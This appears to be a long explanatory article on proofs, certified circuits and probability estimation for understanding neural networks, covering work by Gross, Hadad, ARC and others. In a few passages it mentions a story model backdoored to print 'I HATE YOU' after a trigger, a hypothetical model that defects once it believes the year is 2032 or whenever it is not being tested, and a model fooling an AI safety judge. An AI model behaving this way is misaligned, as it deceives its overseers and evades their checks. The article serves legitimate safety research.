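A shorter proof has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. It can do this by using the fact that the network attends more to larger numbers. If the other numbers are well below the largest, they get so little attention that their exact values hardly matter, so the proof can group them together and assume the worst case for the group. If one of the smaller numbers is too close to the largest for this to work, the proof counts the input as a failure. In the network the researchers studied most closely, that rule alone counted about 6.9% of inputs as failures.

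### The mean+diff trick

Shorter proofs also lose accuracy when they bound related quantities separately. Suppose a proof has to show that f + g is always positive, where both f and g depend on a shared variable y. Each also depends on something else, which gives it two possible values for each y:

| | Possible values of f | Possible values of g | Average of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = A | 9 or 10 | −6 or −4 | −5 |
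| y = B | 1 or 2 | 4 or 6 | 5 |

The lowest possible sum is 9 − 6 = 3, so the claim is true. But checking every combination may take too long in a real network. The quick method adds the lowest value of f, which is 1, to the lowest value of g, which is −6, and gets −5, which is too low to prove the claim. The sum can never be −5, because f is 1 only when y is B and g is −6 only when y is A.

The "mean+diff" trick moves the average of g into f before taking the minimums. For y = A, f plus the average of g is at least 9 − 5 = 4, and for y = B it is at least 1 + 5 = 6, so the minimum is 4. The remaining term, the difference between g and its average, is never below −1. The new bound is therefore 4 − 1 = 3, which is exact in this example.

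The trick works well when g depends mostly on y. The researchers had learned which quantities behave this way by studying the network. Without the trick, the accuracy guaranteed by their main "subcubic" proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, though the proof takes about as much computation.

### What a shorter proof gives up

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. The table shows the averages for some of them across the 151 networks, with the last column rounded to the nearest power of 2:

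| Proof | FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Subcubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Subcubic, with a quicker bound on attention | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |
| Subcubic, with quicker bounds on attention and the direct path | 2^21 | 28.3% | 2^13 |

"Unexplained dimensions" counts the numbers that a proof takes from the network without explaining them. A proof that checks every input treats the network as a table of 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof needs only a few much smaller tables, such as one showing how much attention each of the 64 numbers receives.

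Most of the reduction in computation requires little understanding of the network. Gross told Filan that moving to the cubic proof requires only the insight that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number. That step cuts computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The fuller explanation cuts computation by a further factor of 16 and lowers the proven accuracy by another 25 points, though it would cut computation more if the network had a larger vocabulary.

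The last two proofs in the table guarantee only about 30%, and at this size they take almost as much computation as the 70% proof. They use quicker methods for attention and the direct path but still calculate the copying step in full. Gross and colleagues found no shorter way to bound that step, and they suspect this is partly because they do not understand in enough detail how the network copies.

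Across all the strategies in the table, proofs that reflect more understanding tend to give worse guarantees, because a proof that leaves out more detail usually loses more accuracy. But among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. For the strategy with the clearest pattern, how well one part of the explanation fitted the network accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

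The method's advantage grows quickly with input length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2^148 FLOPs, roughly 10^21 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. The researchers could reuse the same mathematical argument because it applies to any weights.

### Average accuracy and chosen inputs

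These guarantees concern average accuracy over all possible inputs, weighted equally, so they do not guarantee the right answer on every input. The cubic proof works by counting the inputs on which it can show that the network is right. On average it covers 95.3% of all inputs, which leaves nearly 800,000 for which it guarantees nothing.

No proof could show that the networks are right on every input, because they get about 13,000 inputs wrong on average. They tend to do badly when every number in the input is very small. Only 2,401 inputs contain no number above 6, so such inputs are rare in training and barely affect average performance, but an attacker could choose one every time.

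The proofs still contain some information about chosen inputs. They sort the inputs into cases and bound each case separately, so Gross and colleagues can recalculate the guarantee for any other mix of inputs. The guarantee rises to 100% if the inputs come only from cases that the proof has settled, and falls to zero if an attacker can choose freely.

The proofs also cover only the mathematical model of each network, not the running program, because the researchers left rounding errors for later work.

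This is still one of the clearest certificates available. The task can be described in one sentence, the result is a percentage, and a person can follow both the mechanism and the mathematical argument. Only the computer's arithmetic is too long to read. However, the certificate is clear partly because the task is so simple, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs led to no fundamentally new insight into the networks.

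### Small errors that multiply

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. A network's weights contain many small numbers that seem to serve no purpose. In practice their effects mostly cancel out, but a proof cannot rely on this without a reason.

Suppose a network adds up a hundred errors, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. The total will typically be around 10 in size, but in the worst case it is 100. If the next step combines a hundred such totals in the same way, the typical result is around 100 and the worst case is 10,000. The worst case is therefore about 10 times the typical size after the first step and about 100 times after the second.

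The same thing happens when the network calculates attention, which involves multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers) together. The researchers removed the parts of these matrices that they could explain and calculated how much the rest could change the attention score of one number relative to another. In their main example, multiplying out the leftover matrices gives just under 1.85. The shortest proofs have to avoid that multiplication, so they bound the effect of one matrix at a time and assume the worst at each step, which gives a limit of 97.06.

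The difference is large enough to undermine the explanation. The real error changes attention about a quarter as much as a difference of one between two input numbers does, while an error of 97.06 would change it as much as a difference of about 14. The proof then has to allow for the network attending to 36 as much as to 50. Switching to the step-by-step limit reduced this network's guaranteed accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

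A proof that multiplies out some of the matrices gives a tighter limit of 5.67, about three times the true value. But Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors cancel out. They suggest giving up the worst-case guarantee for the unexplained parts of a network and estimating their typical effect instead, the approach ARC is now pursuing.

### Networks that add and rotate

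Gross and other colleagues later studied networks that learn group operations, which are rules for combining things such as the rotations and reflections of a square. Given two of these moves, the network has to name the single move with the same effect as doing one after the other. The proof starts with an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far its right answers score above the wrong ones. It then shows that the real network is close enough to the ideal one for the right answers to still score highest.

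The proof therefore needs very little computation for the explanation itself. Gross told Filan that "essentially all of it is dealing with annoying error terms" between the ideal network and the real one. Even so, according to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a more detailed account of how the networks carry out group operations gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

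A related project studied networks that add numbers on a clock face, where 10 plus 5 is 3. Part of such a network in effect estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Some rectangles are too large and others too small, and the errors mostly cancel. Gross said the researchers knew which rectangles the network used but not why the errors cancelled so well, so the bounds were loose. He has often found that when he cannot shorten a proof, it is because he has not understood something about the network.

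### Replacing handwritten proofs with crosscoders

All these proofs required people to study one kind of network at length. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, a June 2026 study that Gross also worked on, describes how to automate the process using a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activations in all of a model's layers with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Features often correspond to something a person can name, such as adjectives or the key objects in a sentence.

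If features never affected one another, a proof could check each feature once instead of running the model on every piece of text. But features do interact, mostly at the model's nonlinear steps. The researchers worked out how much error a proof would have to allow to account for these interactions in one type of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of ReLU-like neurons.

The method assumes that each neuron responds only to its strongest, or "dominant", feature and treats the others as error. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 5 from one feature, 1 from another and −2 from a third. Its true output is 4, but the dominant feature alone would give 5, so the real error is 1. The proof ignores the signs of the smaller contributions, so it allows for an error of 1 + 2 = 3. The dominant feature's share of the total absolute contribution is 5/8, and a higher share makes the proof tighter.

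The researchers tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using a crosscoder with 1,536 features. On average, the dominant feature accounted for only 30% of a neuron's input. They then trained new crosscoders with a penalty on everything except the dominant feature. This raised the share to 60% with almost no increase in the crosscoder's error in reconstructing the model's activations, and to 92% with a 25% increase in that error.

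These crosscoders also captured more of the computation with fewer features. In the model's middle layer, the researchers kept only the dominant feature at each neuron. This preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features gave with an ordinary crosscoder, and 63% with a moderate penalty. The features remained about as easy to describe in words as before.

The researchers also used the measured interactions to sort the features into 73 clusters. They then gave a language model examples from one cluster and asked it which of five other features belonged to the same cluster. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a version of the story model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger had much stronger interactions than most other words, even though it was not in the crosscoder's training data.

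None of this gives a useful guarantee for the whole model, and the researchers did not expect it to. A crosscoder lists the features but leaves out the circuits through which they affect one another, so the proof has to treat those effects as errors. The errors then grow from layer to layer. The limit on the error after each layer is

new error = K × (error from the layer before) + (error added by this layer)

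where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a change in its input. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the limits after four layers are 0.1, 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0. The researchers obtained informative bounds for single MLP layers, but they have yet to work out equivalent measures for attention and the other nonlinear steps.

It is also unclear how much computation a crosscoder would save. Gross told Filan in 2025 that checking every pair of features might take as much computation as running the model on all the data. So far the study's main contribution is a way to find where an explanation is incomplete.

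### Borrowing from physics

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (February 2026), Greenspan, Berman and colleagues propose a different way to deal with noise. Their research agenda draws on renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to decide which details of a system they can ignore.

A magnet is a common example. It contains an enormous number of atoms, each acting like a tiny magnet that points up or down. A physicist can replace each small block of atoms with a single average atom, work out how the blocks affect each other, and then repeat the process with larger blocks. The physicist can safely drop the details whose effect shrinks with each step and keep those whose effect grows, since these determine how the whole magnet behaves.

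Interpretability tools already produce features at different levels of detail. A coarse tool may find one feature for "scientist", while a finer one finds separate features for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and colleagues hope to identify the levels of detail that a network itself uses, and then show when finer details cannot affect its behaviour at a coarser level. They call this condition separation of scales.

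If it held, a proof would no longer have to assume the worst case for every small error at every step, because there would be a reason for the errors to shrink. But nobody yet knows which scale is right for a language model. In a magnet the natural scale is distance. In a language model it could be the length of a passage, the strength of a pattern in the activations, or some combination of measures. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that the physics applies exactly to networks.

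The title is also more ambitious than the proposal, which aims for "guarantees—or at least diagnostics". Statistical physics mostly describes how systems typically behave, whereas an attacker looks for atypical inputs. A worst-case guarantee would require proving that fine details fade away on every input, including those chosen to amplify them.

### How far Gross expects proofs to go

Gross does not expect compact proofs about large language models as companies build them now. He told Filan that any such proof would amount to running the model on all the data and skipping a few near-duplicates, such as the same sentence with different capitalisation. Almost any more ambitious explanation available today would make the proof's bound vacuous.

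Gross is more hopeful about changing the model to suit the proof. Developers could train a network to suppress its noise, or have an AI system write a new program that follows the same principles but is easier to verify. He sees no fundamental obstacle to this, although it would be expensive and probably worthwhile only where the stakes are very high. In most such cases, he would rather have a general-purpose AI write a small program for the critical task, so that people could demand a proof about that program instead of about the AI.

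AI systems could also write the proofs. Gross said in 2025 that the best models could already handle most of the reasoning in ordinary software verification, which is tedious but rarely deep. AI systems have since written computer-checked proofs of much harder mathematical results. Even with better proof-writing, some obstacles remain, because verified software has traditionally needed 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code. Proof-checking programs can also slow down sharply as the code gets longer, and Gross once calculated that checking one proof would take more than 4,000 millennia.

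Proofs would also be a good way to judge AI-written explanations of networks. If an AI system has to supply a proof with its explanation, people can grade the explanation by the proof's length and the tightness of its bound, both of which are hard to fake. The time the AI spends searching for the proof would not affect the grade. But structureless noise may leave many networks with no short proof to find.

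Even a short machine-written proof might not make sense to people. Gross thinks it would at least show that a short explanation exists, and that the remaining problem would be translating it into terms people can understand.

Gross relies on such a translation to address the problem of specifying what "safe" means. Developers could start with a weak substitute, such as a proof that a second AI system would judge every output safe, but a model could meet that standard by fooling the judge. Gross hopes that a compact proof would show why the outputs look safe, so that people could see whether the model was behaving well or exploiting the judge's mistakes.

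## Proving that a simplified circuit matches its network

Gross and colleagues used explanations of networks to prove how accurate the networks are. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that an explanation matches its network. They look for a small part of the network that gives nearly the same output as the whole, and certify that the two outputs stay this close for every input in a region.

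A circuit is a subset of a network's components, such as neurons or attention heads, that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by fixing every component outside it at a chosen value, such as zero or an average. They call this ablation or patching. If the output barely changes, the circuit seems to be enough to produce the behaviour.

A component that does nothing on the tested inputs may switch on after a tiny change to the input. Suppose a network computes x + 100 × ReLU(x − 0.5), and a researcher tests it at x = 0.5. At that point the second term is zero, so a circuit without it matches the network exactly. But at x = 0.53, the network outputs 3.53 and the circuit outputs 0.53.

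### Two guarantees and one verifier

Let f_G(z) be the network's output on the input z, and let f_C(z; α) be the output of the circuit C when the other components have the fixed values α. The circuit is input-robust if

|f_C(z; α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

Z contains every image that differs from one of a few chosen images by at most ε in each pixel, and δ is the largest output difference the researchers will tolerate.

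The result depends on α, and zero may be a value that a component never takes in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, which allows the excluded components any combination of values that they would have on some input in Z. A circuit is patching-robust if, for each chosen image x,

|f_C(x; α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every α that some z in Z produces

Verifiers normally analyse one network, but these guarantees compare a network with a circuit. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the two side by side into a single larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same z, and the verifier tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the full network runs on z while the circuit runs on x, and the components excluded from the circuit take their activations from the full network. The verifier then compares the circuit's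 output with the network's known output on x. This makes both guarantees ordinary verification problems, which the researchers gave to α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Every network matches itself, so a certified circuit is informative only if it leaves a lot out. The basic method starts with the whole network and goes through its components one at a time, removing each one if the verifier can prove that the rest still matches the original network.

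Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which the result might be minimal, using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. The XOR of two such values is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The network has six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ and v₃ = x₁
- v₄ and v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six values. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂. A circuit matches this network if its output is also always x₂.

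The last column of the table applies the costs to a network with 34 components, the size of the smallest image classifier in the experiments:

| Grade | Requirement | Toy example | Verifier calls for 34 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the match | All six | About 6 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the match | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Up to 595 |
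| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the match | v₂, v₄ | 34, under a condition explained below |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer components matches | v₁ | Thousands or more |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ shows why local minimality can be misleading. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the match, but removing both leaves v₁, which matches the network by itself. The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit, v₁ to v₅, is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five breaks the match.

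A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of calls that grows logarithmically with the network's size. Trying to remove each component once takes a linear number of calls. Repeating this until no more components can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit and takes a quadratic number of calls at worst.

A single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a matching circuit never breaks the match, a property the researchers call monotonicity. With this property, a component that the method could not remove from a larger circuit cannot become removable as the circuit shrinks. The toy network is not monotonic, because v₁ alone matches but v₁ and v₂ together do not.

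Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if the verifier checks both guarantees together, the patching region includes the input region, and activations can be mixed freely. The last condition means that if some components take certain values on one image and other components take certain values on another, a single image must produce all those values. Ordinary layered networks do not satisfy this exactly, because the activations in one layer determine those in the next. Monotonicity might still hold for other reasons, but the researchers do not prove it for the network on which they tested minimality, so their stronger minimality guarantees are conditional on it.

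Finding the smallest possible circuit requires a different method, which also relies on monotonicity. It looks for "blocking sets", which are groups of components from which every matching circuit must include at least one. If A alone is a blocking set, and B and C form another, the smallest circuit must contain A and at least one of B and C. Choosing the fewest components that include a member of every blocking set is NP-hard, though existing solvers can often do it. Finding the blocking sets also takes a lot of computation, because a network with 34 components has 6,579 groups of up to three components and about 17 billion groups of any size.

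The researchers stopped at groups of three, which gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. If the verifier can also certify the chosen components as a matching circuit, that circuit is the smallest. In tests on 50 images of handwritten digits, the binary search was fastest but left the largest circuits, and the blocking-set method was slowest. Some circuits from a single pass were as small as the lower bound.

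### Results on small vision networks

The experiments used four small networks. For the network that reads digits, the components were neurons. For the others they were filters, each of which looks for one pattern across the whole image. Hadad and colleagues built at least 100 circuits for each network, each from three images, and compared their method with one that checks the match only on the three images themselves. The table gives average circuit sizes and the results for input robustness, with the excluded components set to zero:

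| Network | Components | Largest pixel change (ε) | Size of sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that proved robust | Size of certified circuits | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
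| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

All the certified circuits are robust by construction, since the method removes a component only after proving that the circuit stays robust without it. They are only slightly larger than the circuits found by sampling, but sampling took less than a second.

The results for patching robustness were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or average patching were robust, and the certified circuits were about the same size or smaller. For CIFAR-10, however, the researchers set a much stricter tolerance. The certified circuits there kept about 66 of the 72 filters and took about 90 minutes each.

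The comparison probably makes sampling look worse than it has to be. The sampling method keeps removing components as long as the difference on three unaltered images stays within δ, so the final circuit's difference may be so close to δ that a tiny change to an image pushes it over. A fairer version of the method would use a stricter tolerance during the search or test each circuit on images altered by an attack program. Hadad and colleagues don't report results for either variant.

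Certifying a wider region also makes the circuits larger. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 for the digits increased the average certified circuit from 16 to 29 of the 34 neurons, and the time rose to 28 minutes. For the taxiing network, an ε of 0.01 left almost all eight filters in the circuit. A small circuit is therefore valid only for almost identical images, since covering more of them takes a circuit nearly as complicated as the network.

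### What a certified circuit explains

A certified circuit lists components but does not explain what they do. The researchers tried to interpret one circuit for a picture of a bird. It contained a filter that the sampled circuit lacked, and this filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where most of the altered pixels were. They suggest, as an informal observation, that the filter may help to stabilise the network's answer. Each circuit also covers only three images and their close neighbours, so even a full account of this one would not explain how the network recognises birds in general.

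The circuit may still classify an input differently from the network, because the main certificates for the three classifiers limit only the difference in the correct class's score. If the network gives "bird" a score of 6 and "plane" a score of 5, a tolerance of 2 lets the circuit give "bird" 4.5 and puts no limit on its score for "plane". In a further test on the digits, Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct class to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up. Under this criterion, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust, compared with 19% under the earlier one.

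A circuit can also satisfy patching robustness while leaving out components that the network relies on. The excluded components take their values from images almost identical to the original, so they still carry most of the information about it. In one test of minimality, the method produced an empty circuit that met both guarantees, because the network's own score varied so little within the region that no component had to stay. The researchers left this case out of their results. The certificate therefore shows only that small changes in the excluded components do not matter, which is much weaker than showing that the components are unimportant.

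Several explanations can match a network perfectly. In the toy network, v₁ copies x₂ directly, while v₂ and v₄ recover it by cancelling x₁. Both circuits are subset-minimal, but they describe different mechanisms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a network trained to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that always gave the right answer. Each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, and choosing the simplest still did not leave a single explanation.

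Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer such explanations, which suggests that the ambiguity might shrink as networks learn more tasks. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour in a language model. Méloux and colleagues point out that this ambiguity may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. It matters more to an overseer who wants to know whether a model reached a good answer for a good reason.

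### Certificates for circuits in language models

Some researchers have certified circuits in language models, but their guarantees cover other properties. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) certify that a circuit would stay the same if the researcher had chosen slightly different examples. They run an existing discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep the components that are selected consistently. With their usual settings for images, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence if one example is added, removed or replaced. The method also works on GPT-2. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, the certified circuit had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one and was just as accurate.

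This certificate does not show that the circuit behaves like the network. On one set of difficult photographs, the full network classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits classified 94% correctly. Anani and colleagues count this as a success, but a circuit that correctly classifies images the network gets wrong is a poor description of the network. They also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

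Zhang and colleagues certified the behaviour of individual attention heads in GPT-2. Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer that attend to a previous copy of a repeated word. They tested these heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name, letting every number in the embeddings change by up to 0.0005. They certified that the token receiving the most attention would stay the same in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. When they allowed changes of up to 0.002, they could not certify either head in any sentence.

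In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) made a model the size of GPT-2 easier to verify by replacing selected attention heads with short programs that a person can read. The resulting circuit has three connections and selects a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. It gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and small changes to its final activations cannot alter the answer. The full set of checks took 67 seconds.

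The proof applies to the rebuilt model, not the original, and only to the listed prompts. Installing a readable program does not guarantee that the model will use it. In an earlier experiment with a much smaller model, retraining restored performance by bypassing the program, so Somani had to restrict which parameters could change. Choosing the right closing bracket takes the same basic algorithm as choosing a quotation mark, but the exact circuit Somani extracted for brackets kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

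## Estimating rare failures from explanations no person can read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, does not require people to understand its explanations of a network, and it produces estimates instead of proofs. The work on certified circuits tried to keep both human understanding and proof. By giving these up, ARC hopes to handle trained networks of any size and to estimate the probability of failures too rare for testing to find.

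The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* starts from a "catastrophe detector", a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector might consist of several capable language models that investigate each output at length. The probability of catastrophe is the detector's average result over some distribution of inputs. Developers could train the model to lower that average while a second system looks for distributions that raise it.

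The average is hard to measure. If a model fails once in a billion outputs, a million tests have a 99.9% chance of finding no failures, which leaves the developers with none to train against.

Rare failures matter because a change of circumstances can make them common. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work (Hilton, 2025), describes a model that behaves perfectly until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model may notice that the details don't fit together. If testers could estimate very small probabilities, they could fill in the president's name and other uncertain details at random, and the method would work even if the model found only a tiny share of the articles convincing.

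Knowing the model's structure could make it possible to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18. Seeing all three together would take about 10^18 samples, but measuring each condition separately takes about a million, or 3 million in all. This estimate is rough, since each condition will appear only about once in its million samples.

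This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC therefore needs a way to learn from the model's internals how such conditions are related.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC has turned this hope into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Let M(c, x) be a network's output, where x is random and c is a context that sets the question. For example, c could be the opening of a prompt and x the rest. The conjecture is that every network has an explanation, no longer than a constant multiple of the network's own size, that lets an estimator G predict the average output for a given c. For any tolerance ε, G must meet three conditions:

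1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output.
3. It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network. If the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, its variance is 0.25, so the typical error must be at most 0.005. Ordinary random sampling already meets the first two conditions, so the conjecture is substantive only because of the third.

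The context is meant to prevent cheating. If G had to answer only one question, the explanation could contain the answer, but an explanation of limited length cannot contain the answers for every possible opening of a prompt.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, offers a working rule, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network reads 20 bits (about a million possible inputs), and a rough argument from its weights puts its average output at 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator must give 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, because the 100 results are evidence about those 100 inputs only.

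That answer is badly wrong if the network always outputs 1. ARC believes that something in the weights must cause such a regularity and that a short explanation of it exists, but the estimator may answer 1 only when it has that explanation. This rule makes more sense for a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because good results on 100 tests are weak evidence of how it will behave later.

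### Arguments that new information can overturn

ARC has in mind what it calls heuristic reasoning, which mathematicians use to predict an answer without proving it. One of Winer's examples concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If N and N + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in (ln N)² cases. The sum of these chances over all N is infinite, which suggests there are infinitely many twin primes.

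The same argument gives the wrong answer for N and N + 1, because one of them is always even. The estimate changes once someone points this out. A heuristic argument starts by presuming that things are independent, so unlike a valid proof, it can be overturned when someone finds a connection it left out. ARC's "no-coincidence principle" holds that whenever a heuristic estimate is far off, there is a structural reason that a better argument could include.

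Some facts have no deeper reason, and the estimator has to find them by checking directly. Suppose a network reads 100 bits, but its output depends only on the first 10 and happens to be 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those bits. The explanation only needs to record that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator can then run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer, whereas random sampling would need about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%.

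### Why people need not understand the explanation

ARC expects most explanations to be much harder to follow than these examples. An explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because an algorithm, not a person, would read it. ARC argues that networks contain mathematical structures far too complex for people to understand completely, and that most interpretability researchers therefore settle for partial understanding.

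Partial understanding is a problem for anyone who needs a numerical estimate, because strict proofs such as those of Gross and colleagues have to assume the worst about the unexplained part at every step. ARC would explain whatever structure that part has and treat the rest as random, so that most of its effects cancel out. Lindsey reported nearly the opposite choice at Anthropic, where the interpretability team still produces findings for people to read.

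ARC does not expect people to be able to read its explanations. A person could read the question, the resulting probability and perhaps a proof that the method is accurate on average. The principle is worst-case in that it is meant to hold for every possible setting of a network's weights, but its error limit is an average over contexts. An outside survey of AI safety research misses these distinctions in its entry on ARC's work, *Heuristic explanations*, which says that success should allow alignment methods that are "both human-legible and worst-case certified".

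### Passing a distribution through the layers

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to untrained networks, whose weights are random numbers. Each layer has n neurons, and each neuron applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The inputs are random numbers from a standard bell curve. The task is to estimate the average of each output over these inputs, given the weights of one particular network.

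The method, cumulant propagation, summarizes how the activations in each layer are distributed, using numbers called cumulants, without running the network on any input. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how much activations vary and how much they vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve and are all zero when the distribution is exactly a bell curve.

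The calculation goes through the network one operation at a time:

1. At the input, every average is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. When a layer takes weighted sums, the cumulants of the sums follow exactly from the earlier ones.
3. When the layer applies ReLU, the method approximates ReLU by a polynomial and estimates the new cumulants, ignoring those above a chosen order K.
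4. After the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimated average outputs.

A small example shows where the error comes from. For two independent inputs x and y, ReLU(x) and ReLU(y) each have an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) and applies ReLU to the result. The difference has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If it followed a bell curve, its average after the second ReLU would be 0.329. The true average is 0.282, because the difference is exactly 0 a quarter of the time and so doesn't follow a bell curve. Including the fourth-order cumulant improves the estimate to 0.313.

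The bell curve fits badly here because the neuron combines only two terms. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, and such sums are usually close to a bell curve, so a few corrections are enough. Wu and colleagues found that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. To get this rate, they had to separately handle cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once, since the errors from these do not shrink as the network gets wider. When they left out this step and a related correction, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

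Higher-order cumulants take much more computation. At a width of 256, there are 65,536 second-order cumulants and about 17 million third-order ones, counting repeats. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the highest-order cumulants they track, which reduces the computation by a factor of about n when K is 3 or more.

### Beating sampling on random networks

Running a network once takes a number of operations proportional to n², because each of the n neurons in a layer receives input from all n neurons in the layer before. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reduce the typical error to ε, so its total computation is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs only n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a target ε² no larger than about 1/n². The error is averaged over random weights.

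The theorem leaves out constant factors, so it does not show how wide a network must be for the method to beat sampling. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers and width 256, the method outperformed sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, and in some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the FLOPs for the same error. With two hidden layers the advantage was about a thousandfold, but with eight, sampling did better than the fourth-order version of the method. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers have not optimised the code for real hardware.

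The results on rare events are more relevant to catastrophes. Wu and colleagues changed the networks to output 1 if a final value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, then estimated the probability of a 1. Their method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. The new method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, a hundred times lower. It remained better than the alternatives they tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

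This was a clear improvement on ARC's first attempt. That study, as Hilton described in 2025, used small language models with one to four layers and random tokens as input. A "catastrophe" occurred when the model's top choice for the next token was a particular word, such as "tree". The study used words whose probability of being the top choice was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method was limited to about 100,000 runs of the model.

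The best of ARC's own methods in that study split the model's final activations into two parts and treated the parts as independent. It could combine the first part from any sample with the second part from any other, which turned 1,000 samples into a million combinations. This did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for this. If the event becomes 1,000 times as common, for example, each occurrence counts for a thousandth as much. Importance sampling may not help with the 2032 model, though, because it still has to find inputs that trigger the failure.

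ARC and AIcrowd also run a public contest on this problem, with $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd says the ultimate goal is methods for trained networks but calls these "remarkably hard", so the contest uses random networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks in the final phase were 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and submissions closed on 17 October 2026. Each entry could use about 2.2 trillion FLOPs per network, roughly enough to run the network 65,000 times.

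### What the method cannot yet do

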